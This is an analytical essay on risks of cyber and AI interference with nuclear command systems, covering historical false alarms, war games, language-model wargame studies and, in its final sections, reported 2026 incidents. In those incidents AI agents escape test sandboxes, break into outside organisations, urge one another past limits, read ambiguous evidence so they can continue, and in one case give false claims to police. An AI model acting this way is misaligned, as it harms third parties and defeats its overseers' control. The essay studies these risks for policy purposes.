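The Soviet leadership learned of the 1979 alarm from the American press, if not earlier. Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington sent a reply that a senior State Department adviser thought insulting. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

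### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of an American missile from Montana, followed by four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge of checking such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, by Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol (2000), suggests that high clouds had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce background sunlight, but for a short time around the equinox the angle could increase it.

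Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that Soviet ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year.

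Petrov deserves credit, but the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. The system had probably sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several layers of officers above him would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also appear to have called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. If so, not relying on launch under attack helped protect the country.

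His reasoning would have been less useful against a deliberate deception, because an intruder imitating an American first strike would have simulated more than five missiles.

### Canopy Wing and the missing missiles

Evidence that states have planned to attack each other's nuclear command links is weaker. Canopy Wing, the alleged American plan to jam Soviet command links just before a strike, is known mainly through East German intelligence. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, an East German officer obtained classified documents on it, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents described tiny carbon fibres to short-circuit communications equipment, precision weapons to destroy command bunkers, and computer-simulated voices to give Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders.

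Lindsay reports that Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". This suggests that its targets did connect interference with their command links to a first strike. However, they learned of it through ordinary spying, not by discovering an intrusion during a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy, and nothing in their account shows that the United States ever used these methods. Most of the methods were electronic warfare or physical attack, although hackers could now attempt some of the same things.

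In October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman nuclear missiles for most of an hour. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent critic of US nuclear policy, described the incident in the New York Times in 2017. The crews could neither have fired the missiles nor seen whether anyone else was trying to. Officials considered the possibility of hackers before the Air Force traced the failure to a badly installed circuit card. The United States also has aircraft that can launch these missiles if the ground crews cannot, so the president had not necessarily lost the use of them.

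Blair wrote that President Barack Obama then ordered a wider search for weaknesses. Investigators found that hackers might have been able to shut down the missiles' guidance systems through internet connections to the silos, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. Blair also described the discovery in the mid-1990s that outsiders could have taken control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would confirm any unexpected launch order through another source before acting on it.

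Blair relied heavily on interviews with unnamed officials. He described weaknesses but did not claim that hackers had ever exploited them. Still, the 2010 case fits Acton's worry that a government might blame hackers for an ordinary fault. The 2010 failure happened in peacetime, and the Air Force had time to find the card. During a confrontation with Russia, officials might have had to decide what to do before anyone knew the cause.

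Paul Bracken's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020) recounts how the attacks of 11 September 2001 unintentionally disrupted American command links. NORAD had to ask three times for an aviation official to join its emergency conference, and the person who joined after 14 minutes knew nothing about the procedures. Meanwhile, the Air Force was holding a nuclear exercise with live weapons at the Louisiana base where the president's plane was due to refuel. President Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the raised American alert level, but by Bracken's account the White House could not reach the president. No crisis with Russia followed, perhaps because relations were good and everyone could see what had happened in New York.

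### Drones against Russian warning radars

The clearest recent test of what happens when someone attacks a nuclear warning system came from physical rather than cyber attacks. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later another drone targeted a similar radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Such radars are obvious candidates for the sites covered by Russia's 2020 nuclear threat.

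Russia did not respond to the Armavir strike with nuclear weapons. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed the United States and warned that such attacks could lead to a collapse of strategic stability between the nuclear powers. Russia had begun an exercise with its shorter-range nuclear forces two days before the strike, so it could not have been a response.

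American officials told Ukraine they were worried, the Washington Post reported at the time. They feared that Russia might think its ability to detect an American nuclear attack was weakening. A Ukrainian official told the paper that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian missiles and drones, while an American official said the radars had played no part in the war. Entanglement produces this sort of disagreement because each side can sincerely describe the same radar as a different kind of target.

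The strikes are good evidence that damage to a warning radar does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation, but much weaker evidence about an American or Chinese operation against a rival's network. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect a nuclear first strike from it. They could also see what had caused the damage and who was responsible, and Russia had other radars and satellites. After an intrusion by a nuclear-armed rival, a country's leaders might have reason to fear a first strike, not know the cause or who was responsible, and have no other working sensors.

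### Cyber operations that went further than planned

The best-known cyber operation against a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, and the code probably got in on removable drives. It then spread well beyond its target. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The code did little harm to these computers because its destructive part ran only when it detected the plant's particular equipment.

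In June 2017 Russian military intelligence put the NotPetya malware into an update for Ukrainian accounting software. It spread indiscriminately and wiped computers across the world, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States then imposed sanctions.

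About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian armed forces used the network, as did the operators of thousands of German wind turbines, who lost the ability to monitor them remotely. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia in May, and nobody responded with force.

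None of these operations led to war between nuclear powers. They support the view that governments usually tolerate even costly hacking, but also Acton's warning that attackers cannot reliably predict where their code will go. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread to networks unrelated to their intended targets, and could have reached a nuclear network. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the foreign victims of NotPetya and the Viasat attack were mostly businesses, so no government had to wonder whether it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

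Lindsay cites reports that the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems to slow the country's weapons programme. If the reports are right, a nuclear power interfered with the weapons of a much weaker state that was building its own nuclear arsenal, and no war followed. It is unclear what the operation achieved or how much North Korea knew about it.

### What American officials have said about their own systems

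American officials have worried for decades about the vulnerability of nuclear command. In 1979 a Strategic Air Command study group called the warning and communications systems "fragile" and open to sabotage and electronic interference, according to an official history that Gartzke and Lindsay quote. Two years later a wider Pentagon study found that the United States could not guarantee that its leaders would survive an attack and stay connected to the nuclear forces.

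Later commanders also raised hacking as a concern. In 2013 the head of Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command and on the weapons. His successor, Admiral Cecil Haney, told Congress in 2015 that the systems still worked but that the risk was growing as key parts aged. According to the public summary of an audit that year, known gaps remained.

Old equipment can have security advantages, however. In 2014, when the land-based missile force still used floppy disks, its commander, Major General Jack Weinstein, told *60 Minutes* that cyber engineers had examined its network and found it very secure. Hays expects digital replacements to make the wider command system faster and more resilient, but also to add new weaknesses, including in the supply chain. The United States therefore has to weigh the risk of keeping equipment that is wearing out against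 the new opportunities that replacing it would give hackers.

These warnings may be somewhat exaggerated. Commanders often gave them while asking Congress for money, and Gartzke and Lindsay note that government agencies can benefit from exaggerating cyber threats. But the officials had access to secret assessments that outsiders cannot see, and commanders have reason not to reveal weaknesses in a deterrent.

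### Missing cases

Both attackers and victims have strong reasons to hide an intrusion into NC3, since the attacker wants to keep its access and the victim does not want to admit that its deterrent is vulnerable. The public record could therefore contain no intrusions even if many had happened. Historians face the same problem with false alarms. The one on 28 May 1980 stayed secret until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. More recently, the archive released records of a night when Odom, then a White House military aide, heard that a missile was coming from a submarine off Oregon. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

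Even well-known false alarms can be hard to date. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with June 1980.

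There have also been too few serious alarms to tell us much about the risk. Suppose the four American threat assessment conferences and the 1983 alarm each had the same chance of ending in nuclear war. Even if that chance had been 45%, the world would have had about a 5% chance of getting through all five without a war. Ruling out a 1% risk per alarm with 95% confidence would take about 300 alarms without a war. What we know about the checks officers made is better evidence that the risk was well below 45%, but an intruder might be able to interfere with some of those checks.

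The sample is also biased. If one of these alarms had led to a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so survivors will always find a record of alarms that ended safely. Most of the known American alarms also happened when no war seemed close. *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) quotes Blair's argument that warning systems make more mistakes in a crisis, both missing real attacks and reporting false ones, because the other side's forces are no longer behaving normally. Petrov's alarm ended safely at a tense time, but it is a single case.

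Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where officials have declassified documents and Congress has published investigations. Much less is known about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about those in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

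## War games and experiments on cyberattacks and nuclear decisions

Real crises are too rare and too secret to show how leaders would respond to hacking of nuclear command systems, so researchers study hypothetical ones. In most of these studies, people play the leaders or answer a survey, but in a few recent ones, language models make the decisions.

### A war game with 115 teams

The most direct evidence comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports on a game run over two years with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts. The players included graduate students, naval officers in Norway and Argentina, and staff from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

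Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", facing an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played Other State, and a team's plan for the uprising had no effect on the invasion, which made the teams easier to compare.

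The organisers randomly gave some teams an exploit they could use to hack the enemy's NC3 and prevent it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told other teams that the enemy had such an exploit against them. A third set had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert during the uprising | Hacking enemy NC3 after the invasion | Nuclear use after the invasion |
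|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (with the control group) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (with the vulnerability-only group) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising, and 9% did so after the invasion. Each group had fewer than 30 teams if the split was even, so the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to about three teams and could easily be due to chance. But every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the probability of that happening with nine such teams would be about 1 in 500.

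During the uprising, 60% of players in the vulnerability-only teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48% said so after the invasion. Many theorists would have expected the vulnerable teams to strike early, before they lost the ability to launch. Some of the restraint may have come from how the organisers described the threat. One player said "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". A government that expected to lose its weapons in an hour, but could still fire them now, might be less restrained.

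The exploit encouraged counterforce attacks, which aim to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. After the invasion, 43 teams wrote about attempting one. Twenty planned to do it by hacking alone, and 19 combined hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Only four planned physical attacks without hacking, and none of those four had received an exploit from the organisers. Many players considered hacking less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert and the enemy might not be able to trace it.

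Vulnerability had a different harmful effect, which Acton had predicted. Many teams responded by giving lower-level commanders advance authority to launch, or by automating retaliation. Schneider and colleagues give no percentages for these plans, so it is hard to say how common they were. One team with both the exploit and the vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to announce this to the enemy. Under such orders, an AI cyber agent that disabled part of the NC3 network by mistake could start a nuclear war.

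### Whether the attackers were overconfident

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in exploits is more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable. This conclusion partly reflects the game's design. The organisers told teams that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so a team that relied on it was trusting its briefing. The organisers described the vulnerability in nearly the same words, but as an intelligence report of what the enemy thought its own exploit could do, which gave players a little more room for doubt.

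The teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. Nearly a third of them added an attack on enemy NC3 to their invasion plans, and some relied on it heavily, although nothing in their briefing suggested they could carry one out. Some vulnerable teams also planned to patch the weakness, even though they had read that nobody knew how to fix it.

The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. They say such a capability is unlikely unless the target's NC3 is highly centralised and has few backups. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave, and the researchers wanted to be sure that a null result could not be explained by a weak exploit. The percentages therefore measure what people do when they believe they have an excellent cyber weapon, not how often a real government would have one.

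The game also leaves out the situation that most worries Acton, in which a team finds unexplained code in its warning network and has minutes to decide what it means. Vulnerable teams already knew who the enemy was and what its exploit would do, and they played both crises in about three hours. The game is therefore weak evidence about how people might misread an attack, though it is good evidence about how they plan one.

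### What this means for a pledge

In the game, attackers were a greater danger than the frightened victims that most arguments for a pledge focus on. This is a good reason to restrain attackers, but it also suggests that they would find the pledge hard to keep. Among teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves, the share that hacked enemy NC3 rose from 45% during the uprising to 82% after the invasion. Teams that were also vulnerable used the exploit only about half as often during the uprising, but 92% of them used it after the invasion. Fear of retaliation in kind seems to have restrained some teams during the uprising, the milder crisis, but hardly any after the invasion.

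People chose all of these attacks, so a rule requiring human authorisation would have allowed them. A pledge to keep AI cyber agents out of NC3 would have ruled out only the attacks that relied on such an agent. The authorisation rule could still be useful against agents that enter NC3 without orders, but the game included no agents of that kind.

The teams also received the exploit ready-made. A real state would have to spend a long time preparing one, so a government that stayed out of its rival's NC3 in peacetime would probably have nothing to use in a crisis. A pledge not to prepare such attacks is more likely to hold than one that requires a leader to give up a working weapon during an invasion.

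Schneider and colleagues warn that a norm against attacking NC3 may be difficult to reach, and that states could not really verify whether their rivals were observing it. They are more hopeful about networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which would make attackers less certain of success. That is plausible, but the game did not test it. Teams were told that every exploit would probably succeed, with no variation in reliability, so it is unknown how much less reliable an exploit would have to be before teams stopped using it.

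### Whether hacking provokes a weaker response

Many players used the exploit because they thought hacking was less escalatory. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Schneider tested whether the public in an attacked country would agree by surveying almost 1,100 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They described the results on Good Authority, a political science site, and published the full study in 2019.

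Each participant read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) lists nine versions of an attack on a power plant, each pairing a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack with economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider could therefore compare attacks that caused the same damage and see whether the means still mattered.

When an attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported air strikes in response if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55% if it was a conventional attack and 62% if it was a nuclear one. Support after a cyberattack was lower, but still substantial. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find it less frightening without bombs. They also point out that it is harder to be sure who was responsible for a cyberattack.

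Later research complicates the result. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason for the gap is unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support responding to cyberattacks in kind but become willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rise. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that when an attacker can plausibly deny involvement, retaliation becomes more likely but less severe. AI cyber agents give a government a new way to deny responsibility, because it can admit that the agent was its own but say that nobody ordered the attack.

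These surveys can separate the effect of the means of attack from the effect of the damage, which real events seldom allow. They provide much less evidence about NC3, because respondents were ordinary citizens judging damage that had already happened to a power plant, not officials with minutes to decide what an intrusion meant. The wider research has a similar gap. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has yet seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

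### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have replaced the human players in war games with language models. These experiments test how a model behaves when it makes or recommends a leader's decisions. They do not test AI cyber agents, because the model never breaks into a network. A model could be reckless with a simulated arsenal and careful when hacking, or the reverse.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one,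 an invasion and a cyberattack by one country on another.

All five models tended to escalate, sometimes very suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare except by GPT-4-Base, where they made up about 7% of actions. Starting the war game with a cyberattack did not make nuclear attacks more common. They made up 0.17% of GPT-3.5's actions after a cyberattack and 0.21% from the neutral start, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons from any starting point. These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

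Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, which totaled 329 turns, two of the models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

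GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. This fits the general worry about time pressure, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be certain that the deadline caused the change.

Payne's game also included accidents, in which the computer occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one and only that model could tell it was a mistake. An AI cyber agent that exceeded its orders would put two governments in much the same position. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, though it had already escalated to a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. But both accidents ended the game, so the opponent had no chance to work out whether the attack was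 deliberate. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so in one game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

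In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time.

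GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its appearances in Payne's game but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark. The two figures measure different things, because a model in Payne's game had many turns in which to use nuclear weapons, faced an opponent and could lose, whereas each benchmark question stood alone. Neither figure is a general measure of how willing GPT-5.2 is to start a nuclear war. Payne's method can show how a conflict between models develops over time, but 21 games are too few for precise rates. The benchmark compares models and wordings much more precisely but cannot show what happens after the first decision.

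It is also unclear how far either study's results apply to human leaders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that war games are valuable because they produce human data, shaped by the players' professional experience and attitudes to risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that any government will let a machine make launch decisions, but expects AI to raise the risk of nuclear war by influencing human decisions. If so, these studies matter mostly for governments that ask a model for advice during a crisis. For example, officials who found a foreign AI agent in their NC3 might ask a model what it meant, and the benchmark suggests that asking twice could produce different answers.

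### Crises that begin with an autonomous system

The published exercise closest to the danger in this debate is "Robot Insurgency". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Infinite Potential* and ran it four times at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In each session, 11 to 14 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. One session consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had 11 analysts and one current or former official.

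The game began with a huge cyberattack that hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

In the first stage, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before the agent spread. They could not do both, so a government that wrongly blamed China might spend the first week preparing to fight the country whose help it needed. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would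 push them towards more aggressive responses.

A pledge would have to deal with a case between those two, in which China launched an agent that then exceeded its orders. Participants recognised this difficulty and wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also listed stronger defences for military command and communications among the steps worth taking no matter who was responsible.

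The exercise shows what experienced people want to know in such a crisis and how much depends on attribution. It consisted of four guided discussions, with no control group and nobody playing China, so it cannot show how likely such people are to make a mistake. The agents did not attack NC3 specifically, and the participants had a week of game time before they learned the truth, far longer than a leader would have after a missile warning.

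A malfunctioning AI also brought China and the United States close to war in a game at the Hoover Institution. Joshua Keating (2026), who played a senior Chinese military leader, describes the game in Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. His team switched on an AI system that coordinated the defences of Chinese warships but required a person to approve any shot. A few days later, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans aboard a US ship. Every group in the game kept the requirement for human approval, however bad the crisis became. This is encouraging evidence that people would be willing to adopt a human-authorisation rule, but the game can't show how often such a rule would fail, because the organisers scripted the malfunction. The system also fired weapons rather than hacking, so the game did not test a cyber agent.

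In another recent exercise, CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress faced an AI agent playing the Chinese leadership during a crisis over Taiwan in which China appeared to be preparing cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a workshop of more than 60 people on adding AI to a state's own NC3. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* concerns criminals who use an AI model for hacking.

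No published game appears to have put an unauthorised AI cyber agent inside a rival's NC3, but the design of *Hacking Nuclear Stability* could be adapted to do so. Every team would find the same foreign agent in its warning network during a crisis and have a few minutes to respond. Only some teams would know that both countries had pledged to keep such agents out. If those teams went on nuclear alert more often than the others, that would support the concern that a pledge makes any intrusion that still happens more alarming. The organisers could then give some teams a hotline call or clear readings from other sensors, and see whether either made them less likely to go on alert.

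## How AI cyber agents behave in practice

There is no public evidence about AI cyber agents inside any country's NC3 systems. The nearest substitute is their record on ordinary networks, which grew quickly in 2026, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their own models had broken into outside organisations. The victims were companies and civilian government agencies, which are much easier to break into than a nuclear command network, but these cases still give some idea of how much agents can do without people and how well they keep to the limits people set.

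### What agents can do without people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign in which an AI agent did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. According to Just Security, it was the first known large-scale cyber campaign planned and carried out mainly by an AI system. The hackers had to get around the agent's safeguards, and they accepted a real risk of exposure by relying on an American company's product. Because they were running the campaign themselves, it shows what agents can do for a state but is not evidence of what agents might do against a state's wishes.

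Agents' hacking skills improved quickly in 2025. Irregular, an AI security company, found that leading models solved almost none of its expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025, but 60% of them by late autumn. In March 2026 the Trump administration's cyber strategy promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for disrupting networks as well as defending them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had argued that risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to lead the adoption of modern AI, particularly in nuclear operations. That may still be true of nuclear operations, but the administration wants to adopt AI quickly for hacking.

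In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a serious intrusion that nobody had ordered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents found several previously unknown security flaws, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and divided up the work. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

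A March 2026 forecast by the researchers who wrote the Just Security article estimated that agents capable of the most demanding campaigns might be feasible between 2028 and 2030. Such campaigns would otherwise take tens of experienced hackers several months and cost at least a million dollars. The estimate assumed that AI's abilities in software and hacking would keep doubling every seven or eight months.

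That forecast now looks too late. The agents at OpenAI kept up a complex intrusion for more than a week, about two years before the end of the forecast window's first year, and OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to match them soon. The agents did not show that they could hide in a well-defended network for months, or pay for and run their own computers. But a state would supply the computers, so an agent could become dangerous to NC3 before it met the researchers' full definition.

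### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The agents in the Hugging Face case attacked the company only to look for answers to a hacking test they were trying to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted. But they had read online about a stricter version of the grading, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, without improving their scores.

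A victim could hardly have guessed from the intrusion that the agents were searching for test answers. Officers who found the same agents in a missile-warning network would have seen a skilled, coordinated group taking control of one computer after another.

OpenAI was also slow to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were inside by 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Until then, the company could have denied responsibility in good faith. A government might be just as unaware of what its agents were doing, and during a missile warning its rival would have only minutes to decide whether to believe its denial.

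Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the exchange to illustrate how agents could lead one another into behaviour nobody intended. It also suggests that testing agents one at a time could overstate how well a group would keep to a limit.

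OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January 2026, found in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

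The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and then got into that company's database. Early on, it had written that publishing the code would be a real attack if the internet was real. It decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
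- An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped once it concluded that the victim was real. When Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, however, the model usually continued the attack.

The research model's search for a substitute target is the most worrying of these for NC3. An agent that cannot reach a rival's conventional military network might likewise look for another route or target. Because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled, it could find one that also carries nuclear orders.

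Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It took a harsher view in September after re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and now thinks the models tended to interpret ambiguous evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

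Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because people do not usually tell Claude to attack anything and its released models have extra safeguards. Neither reason would reassure a government about a military cyber agent, because attacking is the agent's job and its owner would probably remove any safeguard that stopped it from hacking.

### Mistakes during routine work

Agents have also overstepped on tasks unrelated to hacking. In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service while looking up statistics about Australia for an internal test. They reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that they had opened patient records. In a separate case that month, a model extracted unpublished figures from a state fire-history service in New South Wales.

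OpenAI discovered the health case in August and told Australian officials on 10 September, ABC News reports. It told New South Wales about the other case on 1 October. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", and OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Australia is a friendly country and the data were fairly harmless, so a three-month delay in admitting to an intrusion would be harder to explain to a nuclear rival.

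In October, Anthropic published a similar list, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), of cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web tool. Some involved federal, state or local government websites in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In one of these, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description.

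Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These small cases matter because nobody was guarding against them. A government might require a general to approve an agent's attack on a radar station but require no approval for an agent that collects public information, yet either agent could enter a system it was not supposed to.

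### Whether newer models keep to limits better

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic is not certain why the newer models do better. It found that its released models had generally become less prone to interpreting evidence to suit the task, and that these two were the least prone. More alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, reduced this tendency and may account for some of the improvement.

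It is unclear how well the 30% figure carries over to real networks, and Anthropic is unsure how worrying it is. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figure may overstate what they would do to a real target. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that everything was simulated.

A military agent could have particular trouble telling a real network from a simulated one. Its owners would want to rehearse an operation on a copy of the rival's network, and the more accurate the copy, the fewer differences the agent could use to recognize the real one.

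### From an agent's mistake to a nuclear crisis

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of its forces. An agent entering NC3 against its orders would be accidental escalation. If an officer approves a mission against a conventional network and the agent goes through NC3 to reach it, the case is partly both, since the officer intended the mission but not the intrusion. Horowitz and colleagues wrote mostly about older, rule-based automation, and warned that people could lose control of uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons in conditions nobody had anticipated. The same reasoning applies to software exploring a network its owners have only partly mapped.

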